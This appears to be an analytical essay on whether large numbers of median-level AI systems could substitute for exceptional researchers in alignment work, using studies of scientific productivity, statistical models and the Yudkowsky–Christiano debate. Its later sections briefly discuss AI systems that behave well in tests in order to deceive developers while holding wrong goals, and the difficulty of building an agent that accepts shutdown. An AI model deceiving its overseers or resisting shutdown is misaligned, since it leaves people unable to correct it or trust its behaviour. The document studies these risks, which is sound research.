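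Output fell after the dismissals partly because departments no longer published the papers of the scientists they had lost. Many of those scientists were among the universities' best, so losing 10% of the staff meant losing more than 10% of the talent. The fact that output stayed low is more informative. The colleagues who remained kept publishing as before, but the departments did not find equally good replacements. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so other universities may have gained from these departments' losses.

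### Losing the best work, and gaining new people

During and after the First World War, scientists lost access to work by leading researchers who were still alive. The war interrupted the exchange of journals, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued after the war ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best from home.

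After the First World War began in 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The war disrupted more than the supply of journals, and scientists who lost access to foreign papers also lost touch with the people who wrote them. But the pattern suggests that scientists depend heavily on a small amount of excellent work, including work by people they never meet.

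A median-level AI system can read everything the best researchers have already published, so it starts with an advantage that these scientists lost. Its position would become more like theirs some time after handover, if the existing work stopped providing useful leads and no top-level researcher, human or AI, was producing new work.

Researchers have also studied what happens when talented people arrive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and had different specialities, so *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) could compare Americans in areas where the Soviets were strong with Americans in other areas.

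The American mathematicians who faced the most new competition published less, moved more often to lower-ranked institutions and became less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total. This is odd if a shortage of talent limits mathematics, since many of the newcomers were excellent. The likely explanation is that university posts and journal space hardly grew, so the newcomers took places that others would have had.

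The outcome was different when jobs were less of a constraint. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the areas of chemistry where Jewish émigrés from Nazi Germany had worked, compared with the areas of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from people who were new to those areas, and existing inventors did not become much more productive.

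The Soviet case may understate what AI systems could add, because they don't need professorships. But they need computing power for their experiments and someone to judge their results. If either is fixed and a developer adds a hundred thousand automated researchers, the new work could mostly displace existing work, as happened in American mathematics departments.

### Whether someone else would have made the discovery

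All these studies count papers, patents and careers. The older debate about great scientists is over whether particular discoveries would have happened without them. In 1961 Merton, the sociologist who later described the Matthew effect, argued that nearly all would have. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus independently, for example, as Darwin and Wallace did with the theory of natural selection. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 of these multiple discoveries. He thought many other discoveries look like the work of one person only because scientists drop a project when they learn someone else has finished it.

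Merton suggested that a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of people. One of his examples was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. These others numbered about 30. Some, such as Helmholtz and Rayleigh, were also great scientists, but others were merely talented.

This is close to what supporters of median-level automation need, since it would mean that enough lesser researchers can replace a great one. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 32 discoveries are by definition ones that somebody else also made, so we can't use them to work out how many of Kelvin's other results would have appeared without him.

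A list of multiple discoveries also cannot show how common they are. Price, the historian of science whose theory of cumulative advantage produces Lotka's law, illustrated this in 1963 with a simple model. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of people who reach for any given apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so the chance that exactly k people reach for it is e⁻¹/k!.

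| People who reach for the same apple | Expected number of apples | Discoveries on Merton and Barber's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not counted |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits the list well up to four discoverers. In the same model, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, and only one person makes 58% of those that are made. Merton's list is therefore compatible with most discoveries having a single discoverer and many remaining unmade. The model does not prove this, because it is fitted only to cases with two or more discoverers, and Merton's point about abandoned projects could explain many of the single ones.

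Even if someone else would eventually have made a discovery, the delay may be long. Leibniz arrived at calculus about ten years after Newton. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until other botanists arrived at the same laws in 1900, 34 years later.

A delay like that doesn't weaken a historian's argument, but it could cause a project with a deadline to fail. A safety method that somebody would certainly have found by 2060 doesn't help if developers needed it in 2030.

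The best researchers are not always needed to meet a deadline, however. Suppose developers need an insight within three years, and the rest of the field would take ten years on average to find it, with the same chance of success each month until then. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−3/10), or 26%. If automated researchers of the same ability as the rest of the field did ten times as much work, the average wait would drop to one year and the chance would rise to 95%.

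That calculation assumes that discoveries remain unmade only because there have been too few attempts. In Price's orchard analogy, 5,000 people would leave about seven of 1,000 apples unpicked, but only if everyone can reach every branch. Merton's examples don't settle whether ordinary researchers can make every discovery, because many of the people who made the same discovery as a great scientist were great scientists themselves. Leibniz's work shows that mathematics could have had calculus without Newton, but it is little evidence of whether mathematics could have had it without either of them.

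### Whether great advances rest on ordinary work

Another reason to value a large number of median-level researchers applies even if none of them can match a genius. In 1930 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to people who are "astoundingly mediocre". Sociologists later turned this into the Ortega hypothesis, which holds that great advances depend on a large amount of small, ordinary work. An ordinary scientist measures a constant or rules out an explanation, and someone else eventually uses the result.

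The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea in 1972 by looking at whose work physicists cite. If Ortega was right, important papers should cite a wide range of people, including many obscure ones. Cole and Cole found that these papers mostly cited a small number of eminent physicists. They suggested that science could advance just as fast with fewer scientists. Azoulay and colleagues cite this work as one reason for studying only star scientists.

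Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff repeated the test in 2010 on papers from the life, health, physical and social sciences. They found that highly cited papers drew more on highly cited earlier work than rarely cited papers did, which is again evidence against the Ortega hypothesis.

Both tests assume that scientists cite the work they use, but often they don't. In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read papers on the history of genetics and traced the earlier work that each evidently drew on. The papers cited only about 30% of it. The uncited work probably includes much of what Ortega had in mind, such as standard methods, routine measurements and negative results that saved others from wasted effort. The Matthew effect may also bring well-known scientists extra citations.

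A reference list also cannot show who was replaceable. An obscure chemist may have made a measurement that was essential to a famous paper, but if any competent chemist could have made it, the paper did not depend on that particular chemist. The Ortega hypothesis can therefore be right that such work matters even if the people doing it are easy to replace. This is a good argument for automating the work, since it doesn't require a genius, but it does not support the idea that enough of it would produce the advance without anyone able to see what the measurements mean.

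For alignment, this suggests that median-level systems could be very useful long before they could replace the best people. Thousands of them could repeat experiments, test whether a result holds on other models and search for cases where a safety method fails. Leading researchers could build on this work until handover.

### From losing a few people to adding a great many

The studies of deaths measure what happens when one eminent scientist out of thousands dies, so they don't show what would happen if all of them were lost. Even the Nazi dismissals, by far the largest loss in these studies, left more than four-fifths of German physicists, chemists and mathematicians in place, and many of those who left kept publishing work that their former colleagues could read. Plans for automated alignment research, by contrast, would add the equivalent of tens or hundreds of thousands of researchers,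 all near the median in ability, to a field of perhaps several hundred people.

Nothing in the history of science closely resembles a hundredfold increase in the number of median researchers. The nearest case discussed here is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States, but they increased the number of American mathematicians only modestly, and many of them were far above the median. The effect of adding a few per cent more researchers is a poor guide to the effect of adding a hundred times as many.

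The newcomers who revived subfields after a star's death came from many different fields, and their most influential papers drew on ideas the subfield had not used. Copies of one AI system may lack this variety, though a developer could get some of it by using several different models or by assigning copies to different approaches. On the other hand, AI systems have no careers to protect, so the reluctance to challenge a famous scientist that apparently kept people out of these subfields need not affect them.

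Running more copies would make up for some of the measured losses. In *Superstar Extinction*, coauthors became 5% less productive after losing a star. If the absence of an exceptional researcher had the same effect on each of 60,000 automated researchers, the developer would lose the equivalent of 3,000 of them, but could replace them by running about 5% more copies. Offsetting the 17% fall among the coauthors closest to the star's subject would require about 20% more.

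This works for losses that show up as fewer papers of the usual kind. But the coauthors of a star researcher who died may also have missed a discovery that only the star would have made, and extra copies might not make it, however many there were. Economists who count papers would not see that loss, because a discovery that nobody makes is also missing from the comparison group.

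## When many ordinary attempts can replace one exceptional researcher

Extra copies of a median-level system can replace an exceptional researcher only if each copy has some chance of making the discovery that the researcher would have made. If each does, we can estimate that matching one exceptional attempt takes from about ten to several thousand ordinary ones, under reasonable assumptions. Extra copies may help less if they share errors, if the best attempts are poorly selected, if steps must be done in order, or if experiments are scarce.

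### The exchange rate

We can model each attempt at a research problem as a random draw whose quality depends partly on the researcher and partly on luck. An attempt is a breakthrough if its quality exceeds some threshold. If each attempt has probability p of being a breakthrough, the probability of at least one breakthrough in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p when that product is small. So if the best researcher succeeds in 1% of attempts and the median researcher in 0.01%, 100 attempts by the median researcher are about as likely to produce a breakthrough as one attempt by the best.

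Suppose the logarithm of an attempt's quality follows a normal curve, and the best researcher's average is 2 standard deviations above the median researcher's. If the threshold for success is 3 standard deviations above the median researcher's average, it is 1 above the best researcher's. The median researcher then succeeds in 0.135% of attempts and the best in 15.9%, so the median researcher needs about 118 attempts to produce as many successes, on average, as the best produces in one. The table gives this ratio for other thresholds and for smaller gaps between the researchers.

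| Threshold | Median researcher's chance per attempt | Gap of 1 | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 17 | 49 | 118 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 43 | 196 | 720 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 110 | 810 | 4,700 |

The exchange rate rises with difficulty because each further standard deviation shrinks the tail of a normal curve by a larger factor. Being 2 standard deviations closer to the threshold therefore multiplies the chance of success by more when the threshold is farther away.

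The gap among physicists seems to be smaller than 2. In Sinatra and colleagues' data, the scientist at the 99th percentile of Q had 2.9 times the median scientist's citations per paper, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations of luck. For the best scientist in a thousand, the gap is about 1.5. The gap in alignment could be wider, but nobody has measured it.

Whether 118 attempts is a lot depends on the price of each one. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, one run by a human expert cost about as much as 32 runs by Opus 5.5. At that ratio, 118 median-level attempts would cost about as much as four expert attempts, and 4,700 would cost about as much as 145 expert attempts. A well-funded developer could pay for either if the discovery mattered enough.

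The result changes if luck follows a Pareto distribution, a power law whose tail falls much more slowly. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on economic growth, gives the rate at which n researchers make breakthroughs as n × r × (X/A)^θ. Here r is how often each researcher has an idea, X is the lowest quality an idea can have, A is the quality to beat, and a higher θ means a thinner tail. If the best researcher's ideas are 5 times as good as an ordinary researcher's, X is 5 times larger and the rate is 5^θ times as high. With θ = 2, 25 ordinary researchers match the best one however high A is, because A cancels out of the comparison.

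When results in a field are very unequal, the field needs its best people only if the inequality comes from differences between researchers. If it comes from luck, greater inequality makes the best people easier to replace with ordinary attempts, because anyone who keeps trying may have an enormous success. With θ = 3 the exchange rate would be 125, but with the much heavier tail of θ = 1.2 it would be only 7.

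How much a system's attempts vary also matters. Suppose a system matches the median researcher on average, but its attempts vary only 80% as much. At a threshold of 4, it would succeed about 110 times less often than the researcher. If its attempts varied 25% more than the researcher's, it would succeed about 22 times more often. A developer who tests only average performance could not tell these two systems apart.

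Training can change this spread. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, and warns that a model's success rate on a single attempt and its rate of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of problems and never the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first solves far more problems in a single attempt, but with 100 attempts at each problem the second solves over 99% of them.

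*Blind Spots* (2026) provides direct evidence that AI developers can make up for lower ability with more attempts. It compared a small model, Tmax-9B, with a stronger one, GLM-5.2, on command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of single attempts, while Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. On another set, the figures were 62.3% for GLM-5.2 and 61.8% for Tmax-9B. So 32 attempts by the small model roughly matched or beat one by the stronger model, although GLM-5.2 stayed ahead when both had 32. A program checked each attempt, whereas in much of alignment research someone would have to work out which of the 32 was right.

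### A target that rises

The idea of research as random draws comes from economics. Kortum (1997) used it in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold. In this model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a technique is a breakthrough only if it beats every earlier one. The better the existing techniques, the more draws it takes to improve on them.

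An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), keeps the distribution of undiscovered techniques fixed and derives that the newest of I draws has a 1/I chance of setting a record. This holds for any continuous distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the best so far. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/I, or about 5.2 after 100 draws and 9.8 after 10,000.

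Suppose a field has made 1,000 attempts on a problem, and a developer then adds 100,000 a year. By this rule, the first year brings about 4.6 new records, the second 0.7 and the third 0.4. Progress is fast in the first year and then slows sharply, unless the number of attempts per year keeps growing.

How much additional attempts improve the best result depends on the tail of the distribution of their quality. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that the best of K draws from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent θ grows in proportion to K^(1/θ). With θ = 2, a hundred times as many attempts make the best result ten times as good. An exponential distribution has a thinner tail, and its best result grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 doubles it.

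The 1994 version may be too pessimistic, because its researchers never learn to search in better places. Kortum left out such learning to keep the model simple, but the 1997 version includes it by letting the distribution improve as people do more research. *Innovation as a search process* does something similar by letting X, the lowest quality of a new idea, rise along with the best existing technique. A constant number of researchers then makes breakthroughs at a constant rate. Median-level systems would gain a great deal from such learning if each discovery improved all their later attempts, and they can at least read one another's results immediately.

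Alignment also differs from economic growth in that developers may not need an endless series of records. If a particular method is good enough to make a system safe, they only have to find it once.

### Copies that fail together

Everything so far assumes independent attempts, but copies of one AI system make correlated errors.

The luck in each attempt can be split into a part that all the copies share and a part unique to that attempt. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, the expected quality of the best attempt, measured from the mean, is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. The best of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, this drops to 2.72, about the same as the best of 190 independent draws.

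Correlation also lowers the chance of a breakthrough. If the threshold is 4, then 10,000 independent median-level attempts have a 27% chance of producing at least one, the same as 14 attempts by a researcher whose average is 2 standard deviations higher. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance for the 10,000 falls to about 4%. The drop is smaller than the figure of 190 suggests, because the shared part is sometimes very good and then helps every copy. Exceptional researchers have blind spots too, but they depend less on making many attempts, so the same correlation among the 14 attempts would lower their chance only to about 16%.

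*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more generally that if attempts are correlated, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the formula for independent attempts gives.

Using different models would recover some of the loss. If the 10,000 attempts came from ten unrelated models, and only copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a breakthrough would rise from 4% to about 11%. The gain would probably be smaller with real models, which are related because their developers train them on much of the same text.

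Researchers working in parallel can also waste effort by duplicating successful work. Economists call this stepping on toes, and the usual example is a patent race in which several companies pay for the same research and only one gets the patent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models this duplication by making the speed of AI progress proportional to R^λ, where R is research output and λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as much research would speed up progress only tenfold.

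In this equation the penalty depends on total output, so it would be the same for one outstanding researcher as for 118 ordinary ones who produced as much. If duplication depends on the number of people, the penalty falls mainly on the larger group. With λ = 0.5, matching someone worth 118 median researchers would then take 118², or about 14,000, median researchers. A developer can prevent some duplication by giving each copy a different question, which rival companies cannot do for one another, but the copies may still share the same false assumption.

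### Finding the success among the failures

Suppose a judge rates each attempt, and the ratings have correlation c with true quality. The top-rated attempt then has an expected quality only c times that of the best attempt.

The best of 1,000 independent attempts is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the attempts' actual quality, the attempt it rates highest is on average only 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge choosing among just four attempts would do slightly better, at 1.03. Even with a million attempts, the first judge would do only about as well as a perfect one choosing among eight or nine.

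The judge could also make a shortlist instead of choosing a single winner. If one of 10,000 attempts is a true breakthrough, 4 standard deviations above the mean, the length of the shortlist needed to catch it depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with true quality. At a correlation of 0.3, a laboratory would have to examine about 1,150 attempts to have an even chance of finding the breakthrough. At 0.6 it would have to examine about 80, and at 0.9 only a few. Improving the judge is therefore often worth more than adding researchers.

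*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also separates failing to propose a good step from failing to choose it. More samples reduce the first kind of failure, and better judging reduces the second. Once the judge is good, further improvement has to come from better or more varied proposals.

When no test can show which attempts worked, the best researchers have an advantage even if they are no better at judging attempts, because they need far fewer of them to produce a success. The advantage disappears when such a test exists. For example, a computer can check a million proofs written in a formal language and find the single correct one. Conceptual alignment research has no such test, and experienced researchers often disagree about it.

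### Steps that must come in order

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If a single researcher takes an average time T to find the next insight, and is equally likely to find it at any moment, the first of n independent researchers finds it after T/n on average. Someone must then test and explain it, and the others must absorb it, which takes at least time s however many people there are. A chain of k insights therefore takes about k(T/n + s).

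Suppose a solution needs five insights, each of which takes one median-level researcher two years to find and then three months to test. One researcher would take about 11 years, ten would take 27 months, a hundred would take 16 months, and 10,000 would take 15. Adding researchers beyond the first hundred saves hardly any time because testing already takes up 15 of the 16 months.

This limit does not always favour exceptional people. Someone who found each insight immediately would still need 15 months if the tests took that long. The best researchers are faster only if they can skip a step or think of a quicker test. AI systems that think faster than people could also shorten s, but they cannot speed up an experiment that takes three months to run.

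Some alignment researchers are more pessimistic about parallel work. They find that leading researchers rarely speed one another up, because each follows a separate approach based on personal intuition. If every approach needed 30 years of one person's thought before it succeeded, a thousand approaches in parallel would still take 30 years. But if each had a constant chance of succeeding, with an average wait of 30 years, the first of a thousand would succeed in about 11 days on average. Real research is somewhere in between, and the benefit of more attempts depends on how much of the delay comes from search and how much from development that can't be divided up.

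### Too few experiments

If computing power allows only N experiments, and an idea is useless until someone tests it, then researchers have N attempts in total, whether there are ten of them or a million.

If the gap is 2 and the threshold is 4, the best researcher produces about 23 breakthroughs on average from 1,000 experiments. Median-level researchers average 0.03, or one breakthrough for every 32 programmes of 1,000 experiments. The exchange rate of 720 is still correct, but median-level researchers would need another 719,000 experiments to match the best researcher, and there is no computing power to run them.

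Researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments by putting more thought into which ones to run. Suppose median-level systems write a million independent proposals and a judge picks the 1,000 it rates highest. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the chosen experiments are on average 1 standard deviation better than an ordinary proposal, which closes half the gap to the best researcher. A correlation of 0.6 would close all of it. Many median-level systems could therefore compensate for scarce experiments, provided that they or someone helping them could judge the proposals well.

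In some kinds of research, judgement cannot help, so an exceptional researcher has no advantage. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, describes a "random landscape", where the result of one experiment gives no information about any other. One example is plant breeding that simply keeps the best of each crop, where only the number of tests limits progress. In a landscape with deep structure, intelligence matters much more, because a researcher who understands the pattern can predict results far from anything yet tried. The best researchers matter most where experiments are scarce and someone who understands the problem well can predict their results.

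*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It does this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If computing power stays fixed, adding researchers can keep raising output when the elasticity is above 1, but output eventually reaches a cap when it is below 1.

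Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counts all the computing power available for research, gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second, which counts the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, gives an elasticity indistinguishable from zero. A crowd of automated researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power if the first model is right, but not if the second is. The data are too limited to show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They also treated all researchers as equally good, so neither figure shows whether better researchers get more from the same experiments.

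*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much, although the two estimates may define training differently. In either case, a developer with a hundred thousand automated researchers could easily have more ideas than it can test. This would be less of a problem for alignment research that needs only small experiments or none.

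### When the chance is zero

All these calculations fail if a median-level system has no chance of making the discovery. Even a million attempts would then produce nothing for a perfect judge to find. Price's orchard leaves out this case, because everyone there can reach every branch.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put it back. In their model, people can reach every apple on the tree, while AI agents pick faster but reach only a fraction h of the apples. If people spend x_H and agents x_A, and they find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share left on the tree is

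h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Spending on agents appears only in the part for low apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and work ten times as fast as people for the same money, so r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1. One unit of spending then picks 38% of the apples if it goes to agents and 10% if it goes to people. With ten units, agents pick 60% and people pick 63%. Further spending on people can pick the remaining apples, but agents can't reach any more.

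Two agents therefore can't replace two people, even when one agent can replace one person. Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied programs by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, and then needed a stronger model or better software around them to go further. On this view, each new generation of AI can make harder improvements, but extra copies of an old one can't. As long as people are working too, they can make the harder improvements while agents make the easier ones, but after handover nobody would be making the harder ones.

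Tadepalli has a similar objection to standard growth models, which treat units of research as interchangeable. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks that only people can do. Research requires both kinds of task, so a shortage of either slows overall progress.

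In Tadepalli's model, if AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited copies can multiply the output of the existing researchers by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, systems that can do half the tasks can raise output up to about sixfold, and systems that can do 90% can raise it up to about 370-fold. These gains depend on people doing the remaining tasks. If people stopped, output in the model would fall to zero, even if the systems could do 99% of the tasks. That result is too strict, because real researchers can sometimes find a way around a task they cannot do.

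Repeated failures can show that a model's chance of solving a problem is small, but not that it is zero. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI picked ten very hard mathematics problems from the FrontierMath benchmark that GPT-5, a model from 2025, had not solved in earlier runs, and let it try each another 100 times. It solved none. Epoch AI concluded that 100 more attempts at each problem would not let GPT-5 solve many more of them, and that even all the models it had tested, taken together, would probably level off below 70% of the benchmark.

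A thousand failures in a row are to be expected if the chance of success on each attempt is zero, but they are also quite likely if it is 1 in 2,000. The difference has no practical importance for someone who can make 100 attempts, but a developer who can make 100,000 would be almost certain to succeed if the chance were 1 in 2,000. If all 100,000 failed, the developer still wouldn't know whether the problem was impossible for that system or only needed a million more attempts.

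Breaking a problem into parts can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to solve it. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) reports that when an AI system searched for scientific hypotheses by brute force, its success levelled off, with a chance close to zero for many of the target papers. To succeed, it needed both the right inspiration and the right way to use it. If each has a chance of 1 in 1,000, finding both in the same attempt takes a million attempts on average. Finding one and then the other takes about 2,000, but this only works if someone can recognise the right inspiration before the system has found how to use it.

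## Whether alignment depends on rare insight

Some alignment researchers think an ordinary researcher has almost no chance of succeeding at the hardest part of the problem, so extra copies of a median-level system would not help. The best-known statement of this view is *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. It lists 43 points about why AI systems far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and the last few are about alignment researchers.

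Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has made related arguments, and the combined case is roughly as follows. Developers cannot use trial and error on an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, because the first error would kill them. So someone has to foresee the problems. Very few people can do this, the rest of the field cannot tell who they are, and those few don't speed up one another's work. Other researchers dispute every step. The fullest reply is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.

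### Learning before the first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment in about a hundred years if they could retry after every failure, and in about six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He expects the textbook's solutions to be simple. For comparison, he points out that most neural networks used to rely on a complicated function called the sigmoid. A much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, works far better, but researchers took decades to find it and show that it worked.

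A whole field can therefore miss a simple idea for a long time. But once someone tried the simpler function, any competent engineer could see that networks trained better with it. Yudkowsky worries that alignment has no such test for the systems that matter most. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system with the wrong goals may behave perfectly in every situation its developers test, in which case nothing corrects those goals.

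The history of AI would count against Yudkowsky if not for this difference between beliefs and goals. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. In *PSA*, a 2026 forum discussion about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, one participant recalls that theorists once assumed human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence. Developers instead relied on computing power, data and a lot of trial and error. If alignment is similar, large numbers of ordinary researchers can do most of it.

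Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right the first time it really matters, but he thinks they can learn something beforehand. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try to understand a model's inner workings to a standard nobody has yet met. Yudkowsky had already argued that many problems will appear only in very capable systems. One is that a system might behave well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about midway among them, half of the others will appear only after systems have begun to deceive. Christiano answers that developers must solve deception in any case, and once they have, they can study the remaining problems.

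Christiano also concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures will not force them to solve it in time. He therefore expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He and Yudkowsky agree that such questions exist but disagree about how much of the work they make up.

Physicists faced a first critical try in 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The details suggest that they needed both theory and experiment, though the participants in *PSA* argue over which deserves the credit. The physicists could not calculate from first principles how fast the reaction would grow, so they measured it in smaller, harmless piles of uranium. They knew from theory that the reaction would die out if each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, and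 would grow exponentially if it led to more than one. They had also invented control rods before any pile reached that point. A few people had to understand what to measure, and many more could then help measure it. Alignment researchers can run plenty of experiments on weaker systems, but they have no agreed measure of how close a system is to becoming dangerous.

By 2026 developers had taken many smaller steps without a catastrophe. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that alignment methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, not from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4 in one jump. Yudkowsky expected the worst problems to follow a sharp gain in capability, which had not yet happened even though developers were already using AI models heavily in AI research. One commenter replies that this was no surprise, because the models still depended on people to steer them. Years of safe small steps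 are evidence that developers can learn from experiments, but they are weaker evidence about a step that nobody has taken.

### Who can do the work

Yudkowsky says that very few people notice the fatal problem in a plan before someone else points it out, and that he does not know how to teach this. He argues that paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each would achieve very little. They are known to be geniuses because they worked in fields where anyone can quickly tell good results from bad, and they might do worse without that feedback. They probably lack the ability to notice fatal problems, because it is rare, and neither they nor their funders could recognise good alignment work. He allows that very talented young people who have read the literature have better odds than someone picked at random.

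This objection applies even more strongly to AI systems than to people. Developers train AI systems largely on tasks that a computer program can check, so a system that proves famous theorems has the kind of talent that Yudkowsky doubts would transfer. In his view, a system could equal the best mathematicians and still be useless for the core of alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's test of a core alignment researcher is the ability to write something like *AGI Ruin* from scratch, without prompting. Nobody else had done so by 2022, and he took this as a sign that only he could. If he is right, the "best few" alignment researchers are one person, and automating alignment research at the top level would require AI systems as good as he is.

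Christiano thinks this is a poor test. He says the list mostly collects points that people had made before, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise writing it. His own centre had published a report on how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. He counts at least ten difficulties there that are as serious as the 20 or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ten are not on the list. So at least one other group could find problems of this kind unprompted, although its members had read Yudkowsky's earlier work.

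Finding a problem and solving it may also take different abilities. A commenter on Christiano's reply points out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change themselves. Yudkowsky thinks the two abilities are the same in alignment, but the only evidence he gives is his own experience in the field.

That experience includes MIRI's failed attempt to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. Christiano regards this failure as weak evidence that the problem is very hard, because society had put so little work into alignment and MIRI could not have solved most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated in 2023 that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. Even if all 300 had worked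 for ten years, the larger group would match their hours in 11 days. So small an effort can't show whether alignment is too hard for ordinary researchers or whether hardly any had tried.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* questions whether alignment needs a special kind of mind. Other sciences also need new concepts. Neuroscientists, for instance, often complain that they have plenty of data and too little theory. In most fields the hard part is asking the right question, and a great new theory takes more of the same skill as any good project. AI companies would profit from systems with that skill, so they have a reason to build them even if they care little about safety.

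When a discovery is hard enough, a difference in degree of skill can still determine whether a researcher makes it. But if research skill is continuous, the obvious next step for a developer whose systems are stuck at the median is to keep improving them. On Yudkowsky's account, that may achieve nothing, because nobody knows how to train or test for the missing ability.

Christiano, one of the best-known optimists about automation, first wrote that fast, cheap AI systems could make human alignment researchers obsolete while remaining worse than people in many important ways. A commenter objected that making researchers obsolete was a very high bar, and Christiano withdrew the claim. He now thinks such systems could contribute a great deal compared with people, but that people would still have something to add.

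### Whether able researchers speed one another up

Soares thinks that alignment's leading researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He says that Yudkowsky and Christiano gain nothing from each other's research programmes, and that another able person who joins the field starts a third programme instead of speeding up the first two. Assistants and an occasional like-minded colleague might make a leading researcher twice as fast. Soares has tried and failed to get several such researchers to lead work in one direction. He thinks this is because there are a great many possible approaches, and most people can make progress only on one that fits their own intuitions.

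Soares thinks some alignment work can be done in parallel. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he says that many people can observe the behaviour of AI models at the same time, and that enough of them might come to understand how a model thinks. Developing the right concepts takes longer, in his view, because a field often has to train a new generation on flawed ideas before someone young enough to think differently can replace those ideas. In his simple model, alignment needs 25 years of work that has to happen in order. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also gets 900 researcher-years of parallel work done.

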